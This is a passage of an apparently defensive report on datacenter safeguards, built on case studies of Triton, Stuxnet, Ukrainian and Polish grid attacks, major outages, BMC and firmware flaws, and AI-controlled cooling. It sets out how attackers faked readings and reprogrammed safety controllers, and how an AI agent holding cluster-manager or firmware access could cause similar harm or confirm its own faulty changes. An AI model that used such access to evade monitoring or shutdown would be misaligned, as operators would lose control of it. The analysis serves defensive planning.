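The main lesson for datacenters is that a safeguard becomes a target if someone can reprogram it over a network. Petro Rabigh's safety controllers were separate devices with their own processors, built to a higher standard than ordinary controllers, but an attacker who controlled one workstation could still reprogram them. The same concern applies to a datacenter's management controllers (BMCs) and to any breaker or cooling controller that accepts new software remotely.

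An AI agent could also start with access and knowledge that the attackers had to work for. The attackers spent weeks getting from the office network to the engineering workstation. In NVIDIA's designs, the cluster manager updates firmware across the servers, so an agent with full control of it would start from a position much like that workstation. CISA's point about certificates applies here too, because checking who sent a command doesn't help when the sender is authorized. Dragos thought the hardest part of causing physical damage would be learning enough about the particular plant, and doubted that attackers could learn it through network spying alone. An agent that helps run the cooling would need much of that knowledge to do its job.

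The key switch is the most encouraging part of the case because no software on the network could turn it. Requiring a person to be present to reprogram a device would be difficult for thousands of servers that need regular firmware updates. It is more realistic for the fewer devices that protect a site's power and cooling, which should rarely need new programs. Someone would still have to check that the keys were turned back afterward.

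For the refinery equipment that Triconex protected, stopping was the safe response to almost any doubt. But in a datacenter, stopping the pumps can overheat the servers, and cutting the power can shut down the monitoring along with the servers. A check that shuts everything down when two processors disagree may therefore be harder to copy in a datacenter.

The Petro Rabigh attack is a single case, carried out by people who had months to prepare and probably had a government behind them. It can't show how likely an AI agent would be to attempt something similar, or how well other safety controllers would have resisted. It's also unrepresentative because the investigation began only after the malware had shut down the plant. If the same group had altered another plant's controllers without making a mistake, those controllers would have kept reporting normal operation.

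## Other attacks on protective and monitoring equipment

An early version of Stuxnet, which already existed ten years before the Triton attack, turned the protection system at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant against the plant itself. That system protected machines more than people, which may be why Dragos counted Triton as the first malware aimed at a safety instrumented system.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

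The famous version of Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructs the earlier version from its code and from photographs of the plant. Someone had uploaded a sample of the earlier version to a malware-scanning website in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time.

The centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning a uranium gas at high speed. Those at Natanz were an old design that often broke, and they were connected in groups of 164, called cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that a crashing centrifuge releases a pulse of hot gas that can wreck others. So when a sensor detected dangerous vibration in a centrifuge, fast valves cut it off from the rest. Cutting off several at once raises the pressure in those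 still running, so the plant had a second set of valves, each with its own small pressure controller, to let gas out. Langner thinks Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this protection system.

The malware took over the system's main controllers. It closed the valves around 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade while gas kept flowing in, so the pressure rose in the others. The plant's own program kept running, but the malware fed it, the control room screens and the software alarms a looped 21-second recording of normal readings. Langner believes the malware also misled the separate pressure controllers through their data link to the main ones. The pressure controllers looked like another layer of protection but were not independent.

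Nothing in the plant is known to have stopped this attack, and the main limit on the damage was the attackers' own caution. The malware monitored the pressure and ended each attack before the gas could solidify. Solidified gas could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would probably have traced that destruction to its cause. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early.

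The later version did not interfere with the protection system, which could still isolate broken centrifuges. It also did not need to replay a recording, because it suspended the program that updated the speed readings. Any screen that used those readings would have kept showing the last normal value. Langner points out that if staff had taken off their ear protection, they could have heard 164 centrifuges slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and speed up again.

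It is still unclear how much damage the early version did. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that it could have destroyed between 18% and a third of a cascade's centrifuges, depending on which valves it closed. Up to 20% of centrifuges crashed during the plant's first phase of operation, but incompetent operation could also explain that. The institute thinks the attackers changed their approach to destroy more centrifuges. Langner considers other explanations, including that somebody simply wanted to try something new.

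### Protective relays in Ukraine

Protective relays detect faults on a power line or in a transformer and signal circuit breakers to isolate them. In December 2016, attackers cut the power from a substation in Kyiv using malware that could also attack these relays. The security company ESET calls it Industroyer, while Dragos calls it CRASHOVERRIDE. According to *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), attackers had caused blackouts before, but this was the first time malware had carried out the disruption semi-autonomously.

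One part of the malware operated the breakers, and another deleted files to slow the recovery. SecurityWeek reports that researchers also found a tool aimed at one manufacturer's relays. That tool failed, and the blackout was fairly brief. Dragos attributes this to the attack "as implemented", so it is hard to credit the defenders.

The dispute is about the tool's purpose. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an early report, described the malware as built to disrupt grid operations. In 2019, Dragos researcher Joe Slowik argued that the attackers intended the blackout as only the first step toward wider outages and physical damage. The damage would presumably have come when staff restored the power, because the disabled relays could not have reacted to a fault.

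This reading explains why the attackers targeted the relays even though they could already cut the power. But it depends on inferring a plan from a tool that didn't work, and the attackers may only have wanted to make repairs harder. As with Triton, there is much better evidence of what they tried to disable than of why.

### A worm at Davis-Besse

In January 2003, the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet with no particular target, got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the event in a notice to other plants that August.

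The worm generated so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate. For nearly five hours, staff lost the safety parameter display, a screen that shows the most important measurements of the reactor's condition. An analog backup, which didn't depend on the network, kept working. The reactor had already been shut down for almost a year.

The worm disabled a display but did not affect the equipment that shuts down the reactor. These facts are largely undisputed, though people can reasonably disagree about how serious the same failure would have been with the reactor running. The case is useful for thinking about AI agents because, unlike in the other cases, nobody was trying to blind the operators. An agent's software could cause the same failure by flooding a shared network by mistake.

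### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

On December 29, 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, two heat plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

Each farm feeds the grid through an unstaffed substation. A controller called a remote terminal unit (RTU) reports the substation's condition to the grid company and carries out the company's commands. A local computer displays the same information, and protective relays isolate faults. One device served as both the site's firewall and its entry point for remote maintenance.

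That device was open to the internet and accepted accounts without a second login step. CERT Polska learned that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords, so one stolen password may have given access to several sites. Many of the farms had segmented their networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced the segmentation.

Much of the equipment inside still had its factory passwords. The attackers disabled RTUs, in many cases by loading corrupted firmware, and wiped local computers. In two cases they also deleted files that protective relays needed, which shut the relays down and kept them from restarting. Some of the RTUs could have checked the new firmware's digital signature, but nobody had turned the check on, and a flaw in the product could have let attackers bypass it anyway.

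The grid company could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the national grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped. Local computers with their own passwords survived. The attack was partly automated, and when it failed on one device in a network segment, it did not continue to the next, so a single well-configured device may have saved others.

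Continued generation was good for customers but risky at farms where the relays had failed. Those farms had less protection against electrical faults, and the grid company could not monitor them or shut them down remotely.

### Two heat plants

The larger heat plant supplies almost half a million customers. Someone, probably the same attackers, had been exploring its network since at least March 2025 and had stolen passwords for privileged accounts. On December 29, the attackers used this access to send a data-wiping program to the plant's computers.

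The antivirus software didn't recognize the program, but a separate product that monitors how software behaves detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a modified version that day, which also failed. They did destroy data on at least one server by working outside its normal operating system, where the security product wasn't running. The management controllers in a datacenter's servers give access at a similar level.

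The attackers used a different wiping program against the manufacturing company, and CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it. The program overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting everything would have been faster.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes the attack on the second plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The plant's steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at around 7 a.m. Contractors were doing maintenance, so plant staff assumed they had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks, but it needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

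The attackers had come from a wind farm. Its only link to the site they attacked was that both had equipment on a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with them. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the industry treats these networks as separate from the internet.

The grid company required the wind farm's mobile router to communicate with the RTU over a simple serial cable, and the farm complied. But nobody had set a rule for the router's administration port, which was connected to the firewall that the attackers already controlled. The private network also let any device on it contact any other. One of those devices, a controller at the heat plant, still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control equipment.

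The attackers repeatedly failed to log in to the plant's own firewall, but they were already behind it. After more than a week of exploring, they stopped the controllers that ran the turbine and the water treatment system, and set passwords to keep the staff out. They also reset network equipment to slow the recovery.

The staff reset the controllers, reloaded the programs from backups and got the plant running again without any customer losing heat. They started at about 7:30, more than two hours before the attackers' last activity on the network. The resets also erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder.

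### What Poland escaped, and who was responsible

Officials have given different accounts of how close Poland came to a blackout. The Record quotes a senior minister as saying that the attacks came "very close" to causing one for almost 500,000 people. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* also says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. But according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk.

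CERT Polska's analysis of the wind and solar farms supports Tusk, at least for the national grid, but it doesn't rule out a local outage. The figure of 500,000 is close to the number of people who get heat from the larger plant, so the officials may have meant that plant.

All the public attributions point to Russia, but they differ on which part of the Russian state was responsible. ESET, whose software blocked the wiping program at the larger heat plant, attributes the program with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group that most researchers place in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, attributes it with moderate confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

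CERT Polska instead found that the servers and routers behind the attack matched those of a different group, Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. It thought the wiping program resembled Sandworm's earlier tools too loosely to show who made it. In July 2026, the UK and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The EU's *Cyber / Russia* statement mentions sabotage of heat and power plants in Poland.

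These accounts may be compatible. ESET attributes only the wiping program to Sandworm and doesn't know how the attackers got in. It suggests that another group may have prepared the attack and handed it over, as ESET saw happen in Ukraine in 2025. In its follow-up report, CERT Polska doesn't attribute the attack on the second heat plant to anyone.

### False readings and lost readings

The operators at Davis-Besse and the Polish wind farms knew they had lost their readings, so they could turn to other instruments or send someone to look. The operators at Natanz had no reason to do either, because their screens showed a normal process. False readings are therefore usually worse than missing ones, and they can also lead staff to take the wrong action.

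Lost readings and false readings need different safeguards. A backup display helps when readings are lost, but not when they are false if it gets its data from the same controller. Similarly, the regular timestamp from a datacenter's building management system would reveal that the system had stopped sending data, but not that a temperature was wrong.

Staff can also misinterpret accurate readings. The second heat plant's operators saw at once that the turbine had stopped, but blamed the contractors. Schneider Electric's engineers had made a similar mistake after the first shutdown at the Saudi refinery. If an AI agent caused a shutdown in a datacenter, staff might blame a hardware fault or a colleague's error unless they could compare the times of the agent's commands with the time of the failure.

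### Separation on paper

A network diagram of the second heat plant would have shown a firewall between its control equipment and the outside world, but it might not have shown that the private mobile network bypassed the firewall or that a wind farm was on the same network. Davis-Besse had the same problem with its contractor's connection, and in both cases the attack went around the existing barrier.

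Shared passwords and identical equipment also undermine separation, because attacking thirty farms is then little harder than attacking one. Dragos notes that standardized configurations across sites make attacks repeatable. Datacenters are probably even more uniform, with thousands of identical servers managed by the same software.

CERT Polska recommends treating a private mobile network as no more trustworthy than the internet if the plant can't control or verify its security. It also recommends including these networks in penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the owner's permission. These tests are more likely than a review of diagrams to find a forgotten connection.

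### Equipment that runs without its supervisor

The wind farms kept working because the damaged RTUs only supervised them. At the second heat plant, the attackers stopped the controllers that ran the process itself, so the turbine stopped. A cooling system would behave more like the wind farms if its pumps and chillers had local controllers that held a safe setting when the building management system stopped responding.

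The same design would be a mistake for the servers that run an agent, because the agent would keep working after staff lost the ability to monitor it. Datacenter operators may therefore want cooling to continue when supervision fails, but the agent's work to pause.

### The attacks that nobody found

These cases are public because somebody found them, sometimes by luck. Langner thinks the early version of Stuxnet might never have been discovered if the attackers hadn't left its code inside the later one. At the second Polish heat plant, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because the wind farm's router ran older software that kept its event log through a factory reset.

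As with Triton, public cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks that stopped something or contained a mistake. There is also an opposite bias, because companies have little reason to publicize attacks that their safeguards stopped early. The known cases can show how protection fails, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

CERT Polska recommends that companies report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. This is more than the EU's current cybersecurity law requires, according to The Record.

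## What has gone wrong in the network, cooling and firmware of large computing systems

Ordinary mistakes can show how the layers of a computing system depend on one another, and companies are sometimes more willing to explain mistakes than attacks. Three of the best-known recent outages began with maintenance work, and none of them involved an AI agent.

### Facebook's lost backbone

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, says the outage lasted almost six hours, while the trade publication Data Center Dynamics says seven.

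Facebook (2021) traced the outage to its backbone, the private network that links its datacenters. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check available capacity disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug in it let this one through. Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM it was alarming that the audit tool could be a single point of failure. Facebook mentions no other safeguard that could have stopped the command.

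An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate its web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. If a site loses contact with the datacenters, it stops advertising these servers to the internet, because its own connection is probably faulty. This is sensible when only one site has a problem, but with the backbone down, every site stopped advertising its servers at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find them even though they were still running.

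Engineers couldn't make the repair remotely because the out-of-band network was down along with the main one. Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band network was down. Many of the tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they needed the same address system. An employee quoted in The ISP Column (2021) said everyone was "just sort of standing around". Data Center Dynamics reports that staff were locked out of their offices because the security login ran on Facebook's own systems.

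Facebook had to send engineers to the datacenters. They needed extra time to get in and start work because the company had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and had chosen routers that are hard to modify even with physical access.

Restarting was also risky because power use at individual datacenters had dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practiced for this by taking whole regions offline, and the restart went smoothly. Staff who shut down a large hall of GPUs to stop an agent would face the same problem when they turned it back on.

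### Rogers and its management network

On July 8, 2022, the Canadian phone and internet company Rogers lost its wireless and wired services across the country. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, and full recovery took about 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, is the most detailed public account of any of these outages, although Rogers had parts of it redacted.

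During the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information the distribution routers passed to the routers at the core of the network. The core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. A limit on how much they would accept could have prevented this, but Rogers had not configured one.

Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. Its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded, and by the sixth phase the rating was "low". Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from senior managers. But the earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was poor evidence that the sixth was safe. A datacenter operator could make the same mistake by giving an AI agent more authority after a run of good results on easier tasks.

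The management network, which engineers needed for repairs, ran over the core network that had failed. The operations center had no backup connection through another company. Staff therefore had to travel to the routers, and at first they couldn't see the error logs. They had also made several changes that night and didn't know which one to reverse. They concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, and took about 14 hours to find that the problem came from the distribution routers.

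Rogers employees also relied on Rogers phones, and nearly five hours into the outage the company began sending them SIM cards from its competitors. Its chief technology officer had warned two other carriers about possible cyberattacks. Rogers suspected an attack when the cause was a fault, and it was hard to tell the difference without logs. Staff at the Saudi refinery and the second Polish heat plant had mistaken an attack for a fault.

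Emergency calls failed because Rogers's radio network was still working, so many phones stayed connected to it instead of switching to another carrier, even though Rogers couldn't complete the calls. A backup monitoring system in a datacenter could fail in the same way if it starts only when the main system goes silent, because the main system might keep sending useless data.

Using two suppliers didn't protect Rogers either, because traffic had to pass through both the core routers, made by one manufacturer, and the distribution routers, made by another. A failure in either layer would stop it. Using different suppliers protects a service only if one supplier's equipment can take over when the other's fails. Xona Partners also point out that engineers need to know both manufacturers' equipment to configure it and find faults.

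After the outage, Rogers limited the flow of routing information, built a physically and logically separate management network, and connected its operations center and other critical sites through outside companies. It also gave its emergency teams backup phone service and replaced the risk algorithm. Xona Partners judged these measures satisfactory. The regulator's public file, CRTC's *General Information*, includes a July 2026 letter in which Rogers says it has implemented everything Xona Partners recommended.

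Rogers also decided to give its wireless and wired services separate cores. Xona Partners agreed that this would help contain a failure, but said it would require more equipment and management work. Both cores could still fail together if one team, script or AI agent made the same faulty change to both at once.

Facebook and Rogers both recovered well from the parts of their failures they had prepared for. Facebook had practiced restarting its datacenters, and Rogers had learned from an outage in 2021 to reconnect phones gradually. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, and Xona Partners concluded that Rogers had not thoroughly tested its plan for losing remote access. An operator would have to switch off its usual tools during a drill to find out whether it can stop an agent without them.

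### The cooling failure that stopped CME

CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges from a datacenter in Aurora, Illinois, owned by CyrusOne. On Thanksgiving night in 2025, the datacenter overheated. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report that CME told clients at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time that it had halted its markets. The markets stayed down for more than ten hours.

CyrusOne first described a chiller failure affecting several cooling units, according to Longport's *The deadly hidden dangers of the AI era*. A spokesperson later blamed human error, saying that staff and contractors had overloaded the cooling system by not following the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Both explanations can be true, because an overloaded cooling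 system can make a chiller fail.

Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) describes a confidential analysis of the causes, which shows that CyrusOne first told clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time that day. That was more than 16 hours before CME's email, though Bloomberg puts the start of the trouble about 12 hours before the outage. Even with half a day's notice, the alarm was a weaker protection layer than it would appear on paper, because it relied on people at the site to correct a problem that people at the site had caused.

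CyrusOne responded by adding backup cooling, as Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) reports. This should help if another chiller fails, but it may not prevent a repeat of the original mistake if the new equipment uses the same cooling towers and maintenance crew.

The outage also shows that a tenant can lose its computers through a system someone else runs. An AI company that rents datacenter space may fully control its own servers and monitoring software but still depend on the landlord for cooling.

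### How fast a rack overheats

The trouble in Aurora developed over hours. A liquid-cooled rack of AI chips can overheat in seconds or minutes, depending on which part of the cooling stops. The rate of heating is roughly

degrees per second = power in watts ÷ heat capacity in joules per degree

where heat capacity is the energy needed to warm the material by one degree. Suppose a chip produces 1,000 watts, and the metal plate on top of it and the coolant trapped inside have a combined heat capacity of 400 joules per degree. If the coolant stops moving, the temperature rises by 2.5 degrees a second. A chip with 30 degrees to spare would reach its limit in 12 seconds.

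A failure is less severe if the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, because the heat then goes into all the water in the loop, and each liter absorbs about 4,200 joules per degree. The table uses invented but plausible numbers for a rack that draws 120 kilowatts, and ignores heat that escapes by other routes.

| What happens | Heating rate | Time to warm by 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant stops, chip at full power | 2.5 degrees a second | 12 seconds |
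| Coolant stops, chip cuts its power by 80% | 0.5 degrees a second | 1 minute |
| Chillers stop, pumps circulate 500 liters per rack | 3.4 degrees a minute | 9 minutes |
| Chillers stop, pumps circulate 5,000 liters per rack | 0.34 degrees a minute | about 1.5 hours |

Denser racks overheat sooner when cooling fails because they put more power into a similar mass of metal and coolant. Stored cold water delays overheating without relying on a software decision, but only while the pumps are working. This is a good reason to give the pumps battery power and local controllers that don't depend on the building management system (BMS).

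An engineer can't reach a datacenter in 12 seconds, so the last protection has to be on the chip or close to it. Processors typically have temperature sensors and circuits that slow them down when they get too hot, which reduces the heat they produce. If the temperature keeps rising, a thermal cut-out stops the chip or signals the circuit board to remove its power. This works without the operating system, the network or the BMS, whether a broken pump or a bad command from an agent caused the overheating.

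The cut-out is probably the closest thing on a server to the boiler's relief valve, but some products store temperature limits in firmware, so the protection is only as secure as the process for changing that firmware. The cut-out also protects the chip, not the service running on it. If a whole hall overheats, the servers that monitor the agent may shut down at the same time as the ones that run it. The monitoring servers would be safer in another hall with its own cooling.

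### Why the management controller outranks the operating system

A server's management controller (BMC) starts first. It runs as soon as the board has power, according to the US agencies' 2023 guide, quoted in iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. NVIDIA says the controller can then change boot settings, update firmware and control how the server starts. The boot firmware loads the operating system, which loads security software, logging programs and any AI agent.

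Whatever controls an early stage of this sequence can alter the later ones. Antivirus software running on the operating system is unlikely to detect a compromised BMC, and reinstalling the operating system won't remove the compromise. The BMC is also useful for stopping an agent, because it can turn off a server whose operating system no longer responds to staff.

In 2023, the NSA and CISA recommended mostly basic maintenance for the controllers: a separate virtual network, stronger credentials and settings, regular updates, and checks that nobody had altered them.

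Two years later there was evidence of real attacks. In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, firmware that many server manufacturers use in their BMCs, to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the controller's login. *BTS #54*, a podcast from the firmware security company Eclypsium, calls it the first BMC vulnerability in the catalog. CISA's notice doesn't identify the attackers or their victims, so we can't tell from it how common such attacks are. A listing requires US federal civilian agencies to fix the flaw by a deadline, but CISA only strongly recommends that private datacenters fix it.

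Several findings from 2026 suggest that the advice hasn't been enough. According to SecurityBrief US, the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs in July that anyone could reach from the internet, including some in AI datacenters. Nearly 25,000 had a known weakness in how they handle passwords. A Network World article on the same scan (Plumb, 2026) describes all of the roughly 36,000 as vulnerable, but the figure of nearly 25,000 is more specific and probably more accurate.

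In August, the security company runZero announced more than a dozen new flaws. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that runZero's scans found 86,000 BMCs on the internet and another 120,000 on internal networks. The company's founder, HD Moore, studied these controllers in 2013, and TechSpot reports that many of the weaknesses he found then are still present. Lava's and runZero's internet counts are far apart, probably because they searched in different ways.

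A BMC on the open internet has no effective out-of-band separation. The largest AI companies probably protect their BMCs better than the average owner of such a machine. But an agent working inside a datacenter is already past the outer firewall, so flaws in controllers on internal networks matter more than exposure to the internet. Those flaws are harder to count from outside.

Buying different brands may provide less diversity than it appears to. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* examined how products implement the same long-established management protocol, and it lists affected products from Dell, HPE, Supermicro, AMI and Fujitsu, among others, as well as the open-source OpenBMC. As in the experiment with 27 programmers, separate teams working from one specification can produce related weaknesses. Publishing the code doesn't guarantee safety either, since *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed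 critical flaws in OpenBMC in September.

Boot firmware has similar problems. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an October report by Ars Technica about a vulnerability, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in firmware that most of the world's server vendors and datacenters use. Even servers in different buildings can share a common-cause failure of this kind.

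### Protecting, detecting and recovering firmware

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-193, a scheme for dealing with these problems, in May 2018. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) divides it into three parts, which are protecting firmware from unauthorized changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from attacks. It is still in use. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* (March 2026) treats it as the standard for datacenter firmware, and OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* bases an open firmware specification on it.

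The public draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) bases protection mainly on digital signatures, which let a device check that an update came from the manufacturer and hasn't been altered. It distinguishes an authentic update, which passes this check, from an authorized one, which the device's owner has permitted. An AI agent with an administrator's credentials could be authorized to install firmware, and the signature check wouldn't stop it from installing a genuine but outdated version with known flaws. The draft suggests requiring a person to be physically present before a device goes back to an older version.

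Detection and recovery start from a root of trust, a small component that the rest of the process depends on. Manufacturers often make this component impossible to change, or allow only verified changes. This is necessary because, by definition, nothing else on the device can detect a root of trust that misbehaves. Some devices have no root of trust and rely on another device to check or restore them. That second device must then meet the guidelines itself, or both can fail together.

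Regenscheid prefers recovery from a copy stored on the device, which is usually fastest and may be the only option if the network is down. Recovery over a network is acceptable if it is secure, and having both is better. Facebook and Rogers learned the value of local recovery for whole networks. A server that must download clean firmware through the cluster manager might likewise be unable to recover if the cluster manager had failed or an agent had taken it over.

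Automatic recovery is faster when thousands of machines need it, but it can reinstall the version the attacker exploited. It may also overwrite evidence, as happened when staff at the second Polish heat plant reset their controllers. Manual recovery gives administrators time to copy the evidence first.

For the most sensitive changes, the draft describes a test called "unambiguous physical presence", which malware cannot fake. A dedicated button or a jumper on the circuit board can meet it, but a remote console cannot. These controls are similar to the key switch on the refinery's safety controllers. Anyone who gets into the room can use the button or jumper, so the protection depends on good locks.

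Xona Partners discuss a simpler form of local recovery, in which a router returns to its previous settings unless the engineer confirms a change within a set time. The router therefore undoes a change that cuts off the engineer's own access. Rogers had not turned this feature on, and Xona Partners were unsure whether it would have helped with the distribution routers. For mistakes by an AI agent, it would work best if the confirmation had to come from a person or a separate system, because an agent that could still reach the router might confirm its own bad change.

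### When separation slows the repair

Locks and hardened routers slowed Facebook's recovery from the outage. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, defended them, arguing that much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. His position is reasonable, although Facebook did not estimate how much the locks had prolonged the outage.

His argument applies only to barriers that Facebook had chosen for security. The office login and the repair tools failed because they depended on the broken network. If they had been able to work without it, the repair would have gone faster and the datacenters would have been no easier to break into. An operator can therefore speed up many recoveries by removing hidden dependencies before it considers weakening security.

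Independent access has its own risks, though. Rogers's backup connections through other companies are also new ways into its management network. The contractor's line at Davis-Besse and the private mobile network in Poland were useful too, but a worm came in through the first and a group of attackers through the second. Xona Partners specify that the alternative access must be secure. It also needs an owner who tests it regularly, because people tend to forget about a connection they use only in emergencies.

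How much delay is acceptable depends on the equipment. If strict controls on BMCs keep an agent's servers offline for six extra hours, the main harm is lost work. Six hours without coolant would be far too long, and in some racks even six minutes would be. Operators can make servers slow to restart and reprogram if the pumps and thermal cut-outs can protect the hardware without waiting for someone to reach it.

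## What authority AI agents already have over datacenters

Most of the AI agents that companies have publicly described using in datacenters can read a lot but change very little. On the computing side, at least one exception is OpenAI's coding model, which resized GPU clusters during its own launch. On the facility side, a much narrower kind of AI than today's agents has controlled cooling equipment at some Google datacenters since 2018.

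### Google's cooling controller

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind first used AI to make recommendations for running datacenters. In 2016, DeepMind described a system that had learned from past sensor readings to predict a datacenter's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation wouldn't push the plant past its limits. DeepMind reported that in tests at a live datacenter, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, which reduced the site's overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, by 15%.

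At first, operators at Google's datacenters had to carry out the AI's cooling recommendations by hand. They said this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Google then gave the AI direct control of cooling at several datacenters. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, chose the settings it expected to use the least energy within a set of safety limits, and sent them to the datacenter.

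Operators wrote those safety limits, and the local control system checked each instruction against its own limits. Staff could switch off AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules, and the system switched it off automatically if the AI broke a limit. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings as a result.

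Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, but they provide fewer than eight separate layers of protection, because the automatic switch, the smooth handover and the ordinary rules that take over are all parts of one response. The local check is probably the most independent of the eight, because it runs on site while the AI runs in the cloud. It could still fail along with the cloud check if operators made the same mistake in both sets of limits, or if both checks relied on a faulty sensor.

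The reported savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google measured them against performance before the AI took over, so other changes at the sites may have contributed.

A later trial made a fairer comparison by alternating control daily between an AI and the ordinary rules. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar algorithm this way for three months each on the cooling plants of a university and a large commercial building. The AI saved 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had just tuned the ordinary rules, so the gain over a typical plant might be larger. But the AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when equipment running near its maximum left little to optimize. Cooling equipment in a busy AI datacenter could run near its maximum much of the time.

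*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these two trials as the evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they are not a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's datacenters as evidence without a public primary source showing that their controller used reinforcement learning.

### Writing down the limits

The trials with commercial buildings also showed how hard it is to specify what an AI may do. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed from them. The software could guarantee the first kind by discarding any action that broke a limit. It could only predict future readings, so it kept an action if

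predicted reading + (α × uncertainty) ≤ limit

Here the uncertainty is how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 8 degrees, the networks predict 7.4 on average, and the uncertainty is 0.4. With α at 1, the prediction plus the margin is 7.8, so the software keeps the action as an option. With α at 2, the sum is 8.2, so the software rejects the action. The margin helps less if all the networks make the same mistake, because their predictions will then be similar and the uncertainty will look small.

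Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every constraint in advance. Nobody had asked them to do this so rigorously before. Some combinations of the limits they listed left the AI with no permitted action. A building management system (BMS) that checks an AI agent's requests can only enforce the limits somebody wrote down, so it would miss any constraint left off the list.

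The AI also learned to correct for sensors that had drifted out of calibration. This helps save energy, but the controller then uses different values from the ones staff see on their instruments, and its correction becomes an error as soon as a technician recalibrates the sensor.

*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) says that safety concerns were limiting the use of learned cooling controllers in real datacenters, and that the danger is greatest early on, while the AI is still experimenting. It proposes using the existing rules as a baseline, so that the learned controller never performs much worse than those rules.

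Google's experience is good evidence that operator limits and local checks can contain a program whose only output is a list of settings. It is weaker evidence that they can contain a modern AI agent, which, unlike the cooling controller, can write code and look for another way to carry out an instruction that the local system rejects.

### NVIDIA's operations agent

NVIDIA's AI Factory Operations Agent has much wider access to information. (NVIDIA calls a large AI datacenter an "AI factory".) NVIDIA built it for its own engineers, who previously had to check several dashboards to see why a training job had slowed down. An engineer asks a question in a chat window, and the agent passes the work to specialized agents for areas such as hardware, job recovery, monitoring data and cluster management. These agents compare evidence from the computing, network, hardware and scheduling layers and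 recommend what to do.

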